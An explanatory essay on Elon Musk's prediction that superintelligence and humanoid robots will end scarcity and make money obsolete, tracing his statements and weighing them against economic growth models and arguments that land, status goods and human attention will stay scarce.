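# Elon Musk's prediction that AI and robots will end scarcity and money

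## What Musk predicted, and the terms needed to judge it

In November 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the car and robot maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, predicted that superintelligence and humanoid robots would end scarcity, give everyone a high income and make the money system obsolete. He gave no date for when this would happen. Superintelligence here means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work. A humanoid robot is a general-purpose machine with a roughly human body, meant to work in places made for people and use their tools.

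Musk had said most of this before. He had talked of a "universal high income" since 2023 and of the end of money since at least 2025, and some of those remarks include the dates and conditions needed to check a forecast.

Musk also has a commercial interest in this prediction. Tesla is building humanoid robots, and his AI company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, is developing systems for mental work such as programming. The Economist, in *Elon Musk gives future-gazing vision for humanity*, remarked that his decision to "look on the bright side" of AI conveniently serves his own interests. This interest is a fair reason to ask for evidence, though it doesn't make him wrong.

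### How the prediction grew

In a CNBC interview in November 2016, Musk made a more modest prediction, that automation would lead to a universal basic income (Morris, 2016, *Elon Musk Thinks Automation Will Lead to a Universal Basic Income*). A universal basic income is a regular, unconditional cash payment to everyone, which advocates usually set near the cost of necessities.

On 2 November 2023, in London during the week of Britain's AI Safety Summit, Musk told the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, that AI would be able to do everything and that eventually "no job is needed". He now predicted that everyone would receive a universal high income, rather than the basic income he had spoken of earlier. He also said that AI might wipe out humanity, as Taylor (2023) reported in *Elon Musk says AI will create a future where ‘no job is needed’*.

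In May 2024, at VivaTech, a technology fair in Paris, Musk predicted "universal high income – and not universal basic income". He said people who wanted a job could keep one as a hobby, and there would be no shortage of goods or services. According to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*, he called this the "benign scenario" and gave it an 80% chance.

By November 2025, Musk's prediction also covered money. At the US-Saudi Investment Forum, on stage with Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia, he guessed that "money will stop being relevant" far enough in the future, provided that AI and robotics keep improving. Fortune (2025) included both conditions, but shorter versions on social media tended to omit them. NDTV's *Elon Musk Paints Bold Picture Of AI-Powered Future* adds that he expected AI and robots to eliminate poverty.

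A month later he gave a reason. He described money as a "database for labor allocation", a record used to direct people's work to where others want it. In December, Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying that if AI and robots can satisfy all human needs, nobody needs the database any more. In January 2026 he went further and promised a universal "you can have whatever you want" income. Fortune (2026), which reported the promise, also reported his view that savings would no longer determine how well anyone lives.

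In his next remarks on the subject, in a video clip that circulated on X in April 2026, Musk described universal high income as issuing money to people. Output would grow so much faster than the money supply that prices would fall. This policy works only if shops still take money, so it differs from what he described at the forum. The two accounts are compatible if they describe successive stages: first governments hand out money and prices fall, and later people stop using prices. The phrase "money will be irrelevant" does not by itself suggest the first stage.

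The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis asked Musk whether money was starting to lose its value just as Musk was becoming a multi-trillionaire. "Yeah, pretty much," Musk replied. Fortune (2026) retold the exchange in June, after SpaceX's stock market debut had lifted Musk's fortune above $1.1 trillion.

In July 2026, Musk made the boldest version of his prediction, "Money won't matter in 2036." Ramesh (2026) reported it in *"Money won't matter in 2036" Elon Musk predicts*, as did Kanchwala in *'Money Won't Matter In 2036'*, which included the further forecast that the coming era would bring falling prices, not inflation. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*, described the mockery and also reported that the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla accepted the date, but "only if the politics permits this great abundance". Musk came close to Khosla's point in his interview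 with The Economist the same month, when he suggested that without jobs, a universal high income might require large-scale redistribution of wealth. Earlier, that income had seemed to follow from the machines alone.

At the end of September, after an AI summit at the White House, Musk this time described a future with jobs. He still thought an "age of abundance" the most likely outcome and still promised a universal high income, as Kanchwala reported in *'Most Likely Outcome Is An Age Of Abundance'*. He told a reporter that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world better medical care than anyone present could get. When the reporter objected that this would not help people who had no job, Musk answered that "jobs are going to change", as they always have, and pointed out that "computer" was once a job title for people who did calculations. Sri (2026), a Substack user,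 posted a transcript of the exchange. Hilotin, in *Elon Musk: AI could usher in an ‘age of abundance’ for everyone*, went further and summarised Musk's position as a forecast of more demand for human labour.

This is hard to reconcile with what he said in Paris. The people who used to do sums for a living found other work because there was plenty that machines could not do. If robots and AI can do everything better than people, as Musk argued in 2024, there is no next job to move to and the comparison fails. The two positions could describe different decades, with jobs changing for a while and then becoming optional. The timing still matters a great deal to anyone choosing a career or writing a labour law.

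Musk was still predicting the end of money in the autumn. About two days before the White House remarks, *Elon Musk says money might 'not even matter' in the future* (Fore, 2026) had reported a weaker version of the claim, qualified with "might". Musk made the stronger claim again on 20 October, in a long interview that opened *The Builders*, a podcast by his biographer, Walter Isaacson. In the Chinese transcript in 虎嗅网's *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), Musk argues that robots that act on the physical world would raise output far more than chatbots could, that national currencies would gradually fail, and that physical quantities such as power and mass would replace them as measures of value. In Russia, Коммерсантъ's *ИИ без гроша в кармане* (2026) presented this as a forecast that the traditional financial system would lose its meaning. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, disagreed with Musk, according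 to BFM.ru's *Илон Маск* (2026).

The November statement followed within weeks. On Sunday 6 December, the podcaster Tim Pool released an interview in which debt was the main subject. "The only solution to not going bankrupt is superintelligence robots," Musk said of the United States, and he warned of "total societal collapse" without them. Welch (2026) reported this in *Elon Musk Claims Only 'Superintelligence Robots' Can Prevent 'Total Societal Collapse'*. Robots can help a government pay its debt only while money still has value. In this interview, at least, Musk was assuming that money would last long enough for robots to prevent bankruptcy.

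### The dates

Musk has given dates for some parts of the prediction but not for others. The table lists the timeframes he has given since late 2025.

| When he said it | What he expected | By when | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | Work becomes optional | In 10 to 20 years | Fox Business |
| November 2025 | Money stops being relevant | "If you go out long enough" | Fortune |
| January 2026 | Better medical care than people can get now | Within five years | Fortune |
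| July 2026 | Money won't matter | 2036 | Ramesh |
| December 2026 | A "universal epic income" | Within a decade | Money.pl's *Elon Musk o "epickim dochodzie" i przyszłości AI* (2026) |
| December 2026 | Billions of robots | In 10 to 15 years | 金融界's *马斯克抛出六大预言* (2026) |

For money, the horizon shrank from "long enough" to ten years in about eight months. In November 2026 Musk gave none. (The adjective, meanwhile, has gone from basic to high to epic.)

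The last row matters most for the 2036 date. Musk told Pool that there would very likely be billions of robots in 10 to 15 years, or between 2036 and 2041. He therefore expects money to stop mattering in the first year that he thinks there might be that many robots, though they would have to do some work before they made anyone richer. If the robots arrive in 2041, his forecast about money is five years early even by his own reasoning.

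The November version, by contrast, has no date, so nobody will be able to show in 2036, or in 2050, that it is wrong. Readers can still assess it by asking whether its steps follow from one another and whether the first has begun. But the dated versions deserve some credit for exposing Musk to a greater risk of being proved wrong.

### The Culture

The society Musk has in mind comes from the Culture series by the Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks, which he cited at the US-Saudi forum and has cited on other occasions since. Business Today's *Elon Musk says robots will kill jobs and cash* (2025) describes the setting as a post-scarcity society in which AI ensures abundance and people work only if they choose to. "In those books, money doesn't exist," Musk told the forum. He has also called the series his best "imagining" of the world he expects.

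The novels show that the four things Musk predicts can at least be imagined together, but they are less useful for working out how to get there. Banks called himself a socialist, and in his books the superintelligent machines are citizens that no company owns. So nobody in the Culture has to work out how to persuade or tax robot owners into sharing. In Musk's version, somebody will own the robots, at least at the start, and Tesla hopes to be the company that sells them.

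Banks also saw that some things would stay scarce. In *Look to Windward*, a Culture novel from 2000, a famous composer is to conduct the premiere of a new symphony, and far more people want to attend than the arena can hold. They can all have a perfect recording, but they want to be there in person, so they start trading favours for tickets.

### Four claims

Musk usually runs his predictions together, as if one led straight to the next. It is easier to judge them apart:

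1. Machines will produce vastly more than the world produces now.
2. Scarcity will end.
3. Everyone will share in the result.
4. Money will become obsolete.

Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. Output per person in Britain and the United States has grown more than tenfold since 1800, yet people there still have to choose between a holiday and a new kitchen, so production can rise greatly without ending scarcity. A country can also raise its output by discovering oil while most of its people stay poor, because the gains aren't shared. And a government could pay every citizen a high income in ordinary dollars, so that everyone shared in the gains but still used money.

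The first two claims are the easiest to confuse, because in everyday speech "scarce" means "rare". Economists call a thing scarce if people would want more of it than exists at a price of zero, so that it has to be rationed by a price, a queue, a lottery or a rule about who comes first. If a council makes town-centre parking free on a Saturday, for example, the number of spaces stays the same, and they go to the drivers with the most patience for circling the block. By this definition, bread is scarce even in a well-stocked supermarket, because the shelves would empty if it were free.

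So getting rid of money would not by itself end scarcity. Most countries forbid the sale of kidneys for transplant, so patients there don't pay for the organ, but the waiting lists are still years long.

Abundance is a weaker condition than the end of scarcity. It means output so large that most goods and services cost very little. Tap water in a rich city is abundant in this sense. A glass costs a fraction of a cent, and people let the tap run while they brush their teeth. But the water company still installs meters, because households would otherwise use more, and it may ban garden hoses in a drought. Post-scarcity, the condition Banks imagined, means that almost nothing people want has to be rationed. An online encyclopedia article comes close to this, because one more reader takes nothing from the others. For Musk's second claim to hold in full, houses, surgery and seaside land would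 also have to need almost no rationing.

His phrases fall on both sides of this line. A supply like that of tap water would satisfy "no shortage of goods or services", his phrase in Paris, but not "you can have whatever you want".

The third claim depends on the difference between a basic and a high income. Under a universal basic income, a government might pay everyone $1,000 a month. In a cheap town that might cover a shared flat and groceries, but a person who wanted to travel would still look for work. This is a definite proposal, with a set payer, amount and payment date. Universal high income is Musk's term for a future in which everyone, working or not, can afford a high standard of living. Under it, a shop assistant could leave her job and still have the spacious house and good doctor that today require a surgeon's salary.

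What she would live on is less clear. Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone “universal high income”* explains the concept as a fall in costs: robots make so many goods that everyone can afford the good life, "in a penthouse, of course". On that reading she needs no special payment, only very low prices, though with no wage at all even low prices are a problem. On the reading from April 2026 the government issues money to her, and on the reading from The Economist's interview it may have to redistribute wealth first. Each of these has different winners and losers, and Musk has not settled on one. (The joke about the penthouse is a good one, too. Robots could build a great many towers, but most of the flats in each would still be below the top floor.)

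The last term to define is money, which serves as a means of payment, a unit for stating prices and a store of value. A bakery shows all three uses. A customer pays three euros for a loaf. Because the loaf and a bus ticket are both priced in euros, she can see that they cost the same without buying either. At closing time, the baker puts part of the takings in the bank to save for a new oven in five years.

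Musk's remarks concern different functions of money. He was talking about money as a store of value when he told the investor Ray Dalio on X that people would have "no need to save money", or when he called saving pointless, as Pavithran reported in *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* on 31 October 2026. His idea that power and mass will measure worth concerns money as a unit of account. If people can simply take what they want, money is no longer needed as a means of payment.

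Money can serve one of these functions without the others. In countries with high inflation, people often pay for groceries in the local currency but save in dollars and quote the price of a flat in dollars. Similarly, in a very rich world, the baker might give the bread away and stop saving for emergencies, but still want a unit for comparing a new oven with a new roof if the robots could supply only one of them that week.

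## The case that robots and AI will produce abundance

The rest of Musk's prediction depends on his first claim, that machines will produce vastly more than the world produces now. A baker, for example, can afford to give bread away only if flour, ovens and electricity have become very cheap. Researchers who don't sell robots also think such growth in production is possible. They have worked through the mathematics and concluded that economic growth could plausibly speed up about tenfold under certain conditions.

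### Minds, hands and more robots

Musk explained his reasoning in July 2026 to Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, according to El Economista's *Elon Musk anticipó el fin del dinero y del trabajo* (2026). He said that an economy consists of producing goods and providing services, and he assumed that both depend on how much work somebody can do. AI raises that amount because it can do the thinking. In January he had guessed that AI could already do at least half of the jobs that don't involve "shaping atoms", as Quiroz-Gutierrez reported in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant* (2026).

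A program can't lay bricks. In The Economist's *The full-length interview with Elon Musk* (2026), Musk says that AI still lacks "end effectors", the engineers' term for the grippers or tools at the ends of robot arms. Humanoid robots would provide them. He says that vast numbers of robots with vast amounts of digital intelligence would create a "quasi-infinite economy".

The "quasi-infinite" part depends on robots building more robots. In February 2026, on Stripe co-founder John Collison's podcast Cheeky Pint, Musk called Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, an "infinite money glitch" because Optimus robots can make more of themselves. (In a video game, a money glitch is a programming error that lets a player duplicate coins.) Most machines cannot reproduce themselves. A dishwasher, for example, saves labour but cannot make more dishwashers.

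At an investment conference in November 2025, Musk guessed that industry would use three or four robots for every person, or 30 to 40 billion in all, according to a transcript from The Singju Post.

### AI without a body

In an interview with Walter Isaacson, Musk roughly estimated that superintelligence confined to computers, with no robots to do physical work, would raise the world's output of goods and services by 20 to 30%, or about $30 trillion a year. The two men recorded the interview on 6 August, according to Cammarota's *Elon Musk immagina un futuro senza denaro tradizionale* (2026).

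The figures are the same in two Chinese translations, from 虎嗅网 and 钛媒体, in *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). InternetUA's Ukrainian summary, *Без грошей і роботи* (2026), gives 30% as a maximum. In English, *Musk tells Isaacson "AI and robots" will need to fix deficit* (Allen, 2026) quotes other parts of the interview but not this estimate. The percentage and the dollar amount are consistent, since world output is about $120 trillion a year and a quarter of that is $30 trillion. The exact wording is less certain. Both Chinese versions contain a remark that AI with a body will matter ten to a hundred times more than AI without one, but 钛媒体 attributes it to Musk and 虎嗅网 to Isaacson.

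Thirty trillion dollars is about $3,700 a year for every person alive, but it wouldn't create a new kind of economy. World output normally grows by about 3% a year, so it would rise by a quarter in under eight years anyway. Musk told Isaacson that today's AI is like whales and dolphins, which have large brains but can't build anything because they have no hands. He thought robots and an expansion into space could make the economy a million times larger than Earth's is today. He mentioned a mass driver on the Moon, a long electromagnetic track that launches cargo without a rocket.

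By Musk's estimate, then, nearly all of the abundance has to come from robots. AI's achievements in software, mathematics and office work are weak evidence that this part of his prediction will come true. But he may be underrating AI without a body. A program that designed a cheaper solar panel, or found a faster way to run an existing factory, would raise physical output with the workers the world already has.

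### Why ordinary machines bring diminishing returns

Companies have been adding machines for two centuries without producing a quasi-infinite economy. Economists explain this with a short equation:

Y = A·K^α·L^(1−α)

Y is output per year, K is the stock of capital (machines, buildings and computers), and L is the amount of labour. A is productivity, or how much output a given combination of capital and labour produces. The exponent α, which is between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to capital. Economists often set it at about one third, because the owners of capital have historically received roughly a third of national income.

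With α at one third and a fixed number of workers, doubling the capital raises output by only 26%. To double output, a country needs eight times as much capital, and each machine then contributes a quarter of what it did before. In a warehouse with ten workers, the first forklift helps a lot and the fifth is still useful, but a thirtieth would sit idle because there is nobody to drive it.

Diminishing returns eventually stop this kind of growth. Let s be the share of output that people reinvest in new capital and δ the share of capital that wears out each year. The capital stock then grows at the rate s·Y/K − δ. As capital accumulates, output per unit of capital (Y/K) falls, until new machines only replace worn-out ones. After that, output grows only if the workforce grows or an invention raises A.

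Robots could remove the limit if they can do everything a worker can do, because they would then count as labour. L would be the number of people plus the number of robots, and factories could increase it by building more robots, including one to drive the thirtieth forklift. Doubling both K and L would double output, since 2^α × 2^(1−α) = 2.

Once robots far outnumber people, output becomes roughly proportional to the total stock of machines and robots, and growth settles near

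g = sA − δ

where g is the yearly growth rate. By convention economists reuse the letter A here, but it now stands for output per unit of capital, with robots counted as capital. This growth needs no further inventions. As long as A stays high, the economy can keep expanding at the same rate just by building more of the same robots.

### A robot that pays for the next one

To illustrate the formula, suppose a robot costs $25,000, which is in the range Musk's supporters have in mind. At the November conference, the investor Ron Baron spoke of a $20,000 robot, which he thought would require making a million or even ten million a year. Suppose also that each robot yields $25,000 of net output a year, after its owner has paid for electricity, materials and repairs. To do that, a robot working 16 hours a day for 350 days a year would have to clear only about $4.50 an hour.

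Suppose the owner starts with 100 robots, reinvests half of what they yield, and loses 10% of them to wear each year. In the first year the robots yield $2.5 million. Half of this buys 50 new robots, while ten old ones wear out, so the owner ends the year with 140. Output per dollar of capital is 1, so the formula also gives growth of 40% a year (0.5 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.4). At that rate, the stock doubles about every two years.

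If each robot yields a quarter as much, or $6,250, half of the total yield buys 12.5 new robots a year. Ten still wear out, so the stock grows by 2.5% a year and takes 28 years to double. At a yield of $5,000, it would not grow.

The table also shows what happens with a more expensive robot, a less patient owner and a robot that breaks down sooner.

| Price of a robot | Net output a year | Share reinvested | Wear a year | Growth a year | 100 robots become, after ten years |
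|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% | 10% | 40% | 2,893 |
| $25,000 | $6,250 | 50% | 10% | 2.5% | 128 |
| $50,000 | $25,000 | 50% | 10% | 15% | 405 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | 25% | 10% | 15% | 405 |
| $25,000 | $25,000 | 50% | 30% | 20% | 619 |

The "infinite money glitch" therefore works only if robots that can make other robots also earn back their price quickly and last a long time.

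Even if the number of robots grew 40% a year, their output would be small at first. A million such robots would yield $25 billion a year, or about 0.02% of world output. Twenty years later there would be about 840 million, yielding $21 trillion a year, and five years after that they would yield about as much as the whole world economy does today. So a small contribution from robots now is weak evidence against the argument. Their yield and rate of growth would be better evidence.

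The same arithmetic casts doubt on Musk's dates. At 40% growth a year, a million robots would become only about 156 million after 15 years, and would take about 31 years to reach 30 billion. To reach even one billion in 15 years, the stock would have to grow by about 58% a year. That is possible if investors add money that the robots didn't earn. The world invests roughly $30 trillion a year in all kinds of capital, and $1 trillion of it would buy 40 million robots at $25,000 each, if factories could make that many.

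### Machines that do research

In the example above, the robots of year 20 are no better than those of year one. A second feedback loop could change that. If AI can do research, a larger economy can run more AI researchers. They find ways to make robots cheaper and more useful, and the economy grows again.

The loop has to overcome the tendency of research to get harder. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors estimated in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. A common way to write this down is

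growth rate of A = c·S^λ / A^φ

A is productivity, as in the first equation, and S is research effort. The constant c sets the scale. The exponent λ measures how much extra researchers help, and it is below 1 if they hinder each other or duplicate work. The exponent φ measures how quickly discoveries become harder as knowledge advances.

As long as all the researchers are people, S can't grow much faster than the population for long, and productivity grows slowly. If the researchers are AI systems, S can grow along with A, because better technology supplies more and better researchers. In the simplest case, S is proportional to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−φ). Progress then speeds up if λ is larger than φ and slows down if it is smaller.

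Suppose that AI researchers take a year to double their own productivity, so that they can put twice as much effort into the next doubling. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, the second takes nine months, the third takes less than seven, and in theory the whole endless series fits into four years. If each doubling takes three times as much work, the second takes 18 months and the third 27, and the acceleration never comes. (In practice the endless series would run into something else first. Chips are limited, and a drug trial or a fatigue test on a knee joint takes as long as it takes.)

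Better technology could also make up for a robot's low initial yield. If research raised the $6,250 yield by 10% a year, it would pass $25,000 in about 15 years, and growth in the stock of robots would rise from 2.5% a year to 40%. AI and robots could help each other in this research. According to 钛媒体, Musk told Isaacson that robots could build laboratories and carry out experiments. That would matter a great deal in chemistry or medicine, where an idea is worth little until somebody has tested it.

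### What the formal studies find

In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) asked whether AI could speed up economic growth about tenfold, from about 3% a year to 30%. At 30%, world output would be almost 14 times larger after a decade. With today's population, average output per person would rise from about $15,000 a year to about $200,000, more than twice the present American average and enough that most people would call it abundance.

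They identify three drivers. The first is increasing returns to scale, in which doubling all inputs more than doubles output. For much of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, some of which produced more food. This loop broke when richer families began to have fewer children. AI could restore it by letting society again turn extra output into extra workers. The second is speed, because a company can copy a program onto new chips in minutes, while raising a new human worker takes about two decades. The third is the jump in output from automating a lot of work in a short time. If automation raised output tenfold within ten years and then stopped, growth in those years would still average about 26% a year.

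Erdil and Besiroglu then consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people want. They judge that these do not decisively rule out explosive growth, which they call plausible if AI can broadly substitute for human labour, but they warn against high confidence in it. The warning is important because individually weak objections can add up. If each of nine independent obstacles had a one-in-ten chance of preventing explosive growth, the chance of getting past all nine would be 39%.

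Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) looks more closely at how machines could replace workers. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do any mental task a person can. In the paper's model, tasks differ in how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and the results depend on whether machines can eventually do them all. If some harder task always remains for people, output and wages keep rising at about the pace of the past century, which Korinek's *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) puts at about 2% a year for output. If no such task remains, output can grow much faster as machines approach the last task, while wages collapse. In the most aggressive scenario, machines can do every task within five years.

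So the same model can produce either a century of ordinary growth or an explosion in growth, even though AI improves in both cases. The outcome depends on how hard the last few tasks are to automate, and there is no good way to measure that in advance. Korinek and Suh also find that computing power may earn very high returns at first, but once people have accumulated enough of it, it may earn no more than any other kind of capital.

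*GATE* (2025), a more detailed model from the research group Epoch AI, links computing power to AI progress, AI progress to the automation of work, and automation to investment and growth. Unlike the robot example, it includes adjustment costs, the extra expense of expanding quickly. A company that tried to build ten factories in the time it usually takes to build one would pay more for each, because all ten would need the same cranes and engineers at once. The model is also semi-endogenous, meaning that technological progress comes from research inside the economy but becomes harder over time, as φ describes. Epoch AI has put the model online so that users can test their own assumptions.

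This makes GATE useful for finding out which assumptions matter, but it can't show which are true. The same goes for the other studies. They all find, in somewhat different ways, that growth could explode if machines can replace workers almost completely, but none shows that machines will be able to do so. Their agreement is evidence that Musk's conclusion follows from his premises, contrary to what many people assume.

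### What has to be true

The argument depends most on the premise that robots can fully replace human labor. Suppose robots could do 90% of the work in every product, but people had to do the other 10% and no amount of robot work could make up for it. If every worker moved to that 10%, output could rise tenfold but no further, however many robots were built. That would be an enormous gain, but far short of a millionfold rise. Robots would also have to make every part of a robot, including the chips. If they could assemble each other but still relied on a few human-run factories for one component, the number of robots could grow no faster than the supply of that component.

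The argument also depends on cheap robots. In the example, each robot must yield more than a fifth of its price every year for the owner's stock of robots to grow at all, and much more for it to grow explosively. Research could lower the price and raise the yield, so poor results from the first models would do more to delay the predicted abundance than to refute the argument.

The premise about energy and materials is harder to judge because it depends on how quickly they can be supplied as well as how much is needed. The metal seems manageable. Thirty billion robots of 60 kilograms each would weigh 1.8 billion tonnes, close to the world's annual steel output. Electricity is a bigger problem. If each robot drew 300 watts on average, about as much as a gaming computer, they would need around two and a half times all the electricity the world generates, not counting the mines, factories and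 data centres behind them. It is physically possible for solar farms in sunny places to supply this from an area a little larger than France, but they would still have to be built.

Some inputs, such as land, can't grow with the number of robots, so they bring back diminishing returns, though perhaps quite late. Suppose that inputs in fixed supply have an exponent of one fifth in the production equation, and capital and robots together have four fifths. A thousandfold increase in robots and other machines would then cut the yield per robot to a quarter, from $25,000 to $6,250, and growth would nearly vanish. But by then the robots would be producing 250 times as much as at the start. Limited land could thus prevent a quasi-infinite economy but still allow a very rich one. The calculation assumes that producers can partly make up for a missing input by using more of the others, as when a city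 with little land builds upwards. If they can't, they reach the limit much sooner.

Musk accepts that some inputs are already short. In the February podcast, he said electricity output outside China was more or less flat, according to Dwarkesh Patel's transcript. In July he told The Economist that manufacturers outside China were making AI chips faster than new power was coming online. He wants to get around the power shortage by putting solar-powered data centres in orbit. After that, he expects chips to become the limit again.

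## The case that scarcity will remain

The shortages Musk admits to could pass, because factories can make more solar panels and chips. But factories cannot make more Californian coast, and only one runner can win a race. Economists who expect scarcity to last think people would spend a growing share of their money on such things as everything else became cheap. If so, Musk's second claim, the end of scarcity, would fail even if machines produced as much as he predicts.

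### Land and the permission to build on it

Buyers compete for location, so desirable land would stay scarce even if robots irrigated deserts to make more of the world's plentiful land usable. A flat in central Paris is expensive because of the jobs, restaurants and people already around it, and a builder can't reproduce those somewhere else.

Song (2026) shows in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* that whether rents rise when machine-made goods become cheaper depends on how much more of those goods people buy. Suppose a household has $1,000 a week. It spends $400 on machine-made goods and splits the other $600 evenly between rent and everything else. If machine-made goods fall to half their price and the household buys the same quantity, it has $800 left and can offer $400 for its flat instead of $300. Its neighbours can do the same, and since there are no more flats than before, rents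 rise by a third. But if households buy so much more that each spends $450 on machine-made goods, each has only $275 left for rent, and rents fall.

Song's model leaves out new construction, which often depends more on permission than on land. In southern England, farmland costs roughly £25,000 a hectare, while a hectare with permission for houses commonly costs more than £1 million. A council could vote to relieve the shortage of land with permission, without any help from robots, but councils refuse permission partly to protect other scarce things, such as a view or a quiet street. If robots could build a tower in a week, the neighbours would probably object more, and the planning inquiry would take far longer than the construction.

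People also need permission to use some roads and airspace. In *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), the economist Philip Trammell lists restricted road lanes, cleared flight paths for private jets, natural beaches and historical artefacts among the goods that may stay scarce.

### Energy and minerals

Ore is finite, but mines rarely run out completely. When copper becomes expensive, companies dig poorer ore, recycle more scrap and switch to aluminium where they can. In 1980 the economist Julian Simon bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich that five metals would be cheaper in 1990, after inflation, and he won on all five, though Ehrlich would have won the same bet in many other decades. Mining makes up only 1.2% of American output, by Trammell's figures, so minerals are far from dominating the economy. Billions of robots would make digging cheaper but would also need a lot of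 metal, and nobody knows which effect would be larger.

The limit on energy is more distant. The Earth receives about 9,000 times as much energy from the sun as humanity uses. If energy use grew by 3% a year, it would take about three centuries to reach that amount. At 30% a year, the rate in the explosive-growth studies, it would take about 35 years. The economy Musk describes would therefore reach the limit within one working life, unless growth slowed or, as Musk hopes, industry moved into space.

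### Positional goods

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch described positional goods, which people value because others don't have them. "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better," he wrote. A university degree, for example, gets its holder an interview when few people have one. Once most applicants have one, employers ask for a master's degree, and everybody has spent three more years studying for the same jobs.

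Machines can't relieve this kind of scarcity by producing more, because a larger supply defeats the purpose of the good. They may even make competing more expensive. If AI makes legal work cheap, both sides in a lawsuit can file a thousand more pages, but still only one can win. Trammell calls such products "contest goods" and includes weapons, marketing and cybersecurity. He points out that spending on them could stay high or even rise in a very rich world. Legal spending might shrink once extra pages stopped changing verdicts, but military spending would have no such limit in an arms race where the bigger army always wins.

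Some experimental evidence suggests that people want exclusivity for its own sake. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas describes experiments he ran with Kristóf Madarász in which people bid for a product. They offered roughly twice as much when they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it. The product was the same, and the bidders were anonymous, so nobody could show off.

People can partly escape Hirsch's trap by inventing more contests. A town with one football club has one captain, but it can also have a chess champion and a gardening prize. Those alternatives may not satisfy someone who wanted to be captain.

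### Attention from other people

Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago and Google DeepMind, thinks human involvement will become one of the main scarce goods. He uses the term "relational sector" for goods and services that people value partly because a person provides them, such as teaching, nursing, therapy and hospitality. He opens with the example of Starbucks, which automated much of its coffee-making and cut staff, then decided this had been a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

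In another experiment, Imas and Graelin Mandel had people bid for art prints. Being the only copy raised the value of a human-made print by 44% and that of an AI-made print by 21%. Imas made a stronger claim in a conversation with Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, saying that the number of copies made no difference to the AI version. Even the smaller difference found in the experiment suggests that people regard machine-made things as easy to copy. But findings about art prints may not apply to hospital care, and Imas told Patel that economists lack the data to say which jobs are relational. To find out, they would have to ask customers how much more they would pay to keep a person doing each task.

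He also points to how the rich spend their money. In 2022 the top fifth of American households spent 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, and the gap was much wider for eating out, entertainment and education. So if everyone became rich, people might buy more personal services.

Trammell doubts this, because today's rich can choose only from goods that already exist. He expects AI to invent new ones that compete for people's time. Hearing a human pianist takes up an evening, and if something far more enjoyable is available, the listener may stay at home even when the concert is free. Her time is also scarce. Even if a machine gave her a thousand films, she would still need two hours to watch each one.

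### Why spending moves to whatever improves slowest

Trammell and Imas disagree about what people will spend their money on, but both assume that people will spend a smaller share of it on things that become plentiful. The economist William Baumol described this pattern in 1967. When car factories become more productive, they can pay higher wages. Barbers still need half an hour for a haircut, but barbershops have to raise wages too or lose their staff, so haircuts become more expensive compared with cars. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Better factories have made televisions and food cheaper in the same way, but The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* explains that neither is a good substitute for health care or education, which now take a larger share of income.

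Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, built this idea into a model of automation. They conclude that growth may depend less on what an economy does well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". A small example shows the mechanism:

Y = [0.5·X^(−1) + 0.5·Z^(−1)]^(−1)

Y is total output, X is what machines make, and Z is what they cannot make. X might be manufactured goods and Z hours of personal care. The exponent of −1 means that the two are poor substitutes, so more televisions do little for a patient who needs help washing. Z stays at 1 throughout the table.

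| X | Total output | Share of spending on X | Price of one unit of Z, in units of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 1 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 10% | 81 |
| 99 | 1.98 | 1% | 9,801 |
| 999 | 1.998 | 0.1% | 998,001 |
| Unlimited | 2 | Almost nothing | Unlimited |

Machines make 99 times as much in the third row as in the first, but output hasn't quite doubled. X has become so cheap that people spend only 1% of their money on it. Doubling X would add half a percent to output, while doubling Z would almost double output. If X grew by 30% a year, it would reach 99 in under 18 years. Output would grow by 13% in the first of those years and by 0.3% in the last.

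Computing has followed a similar path. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the slow tasks "weak links". A desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet American income per person kept growing by about 2% a year. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) repeats two of Jones's examples. Software is about 2% of the American economy, so unlimited free software would make the country only about 2% richer. If AI took over all mental work, which he counts as half of all inputs, output would rise by 19%.

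That is close to Musk's own guess of 20 to 30% for superintelligence without robots. But the result depends heavily on how poor the substitutes are. The formula above also gives each half of the economy equal weight, but with its exponent of −1, unlimited X raises output by 100%. An exponent of −4 gives 19%. No one has measured the right exponent for an economy full of superintelligent machines.

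Workers do well in this kind of economy. In one example from Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year until they do nearly everything. Workers still receive around two-thirds of national income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive.

### When machines can make the scarce thing too

The ceiling of 2 holds only while machines can't make Z or a good substitute for it. If X and Z were good substitutes, with an exponent of +0.5 in the formula and an outer exponent of 2, an X of 99 would give an output of about 30. People would spend 91% of their money on X, and output would have no ceiling.

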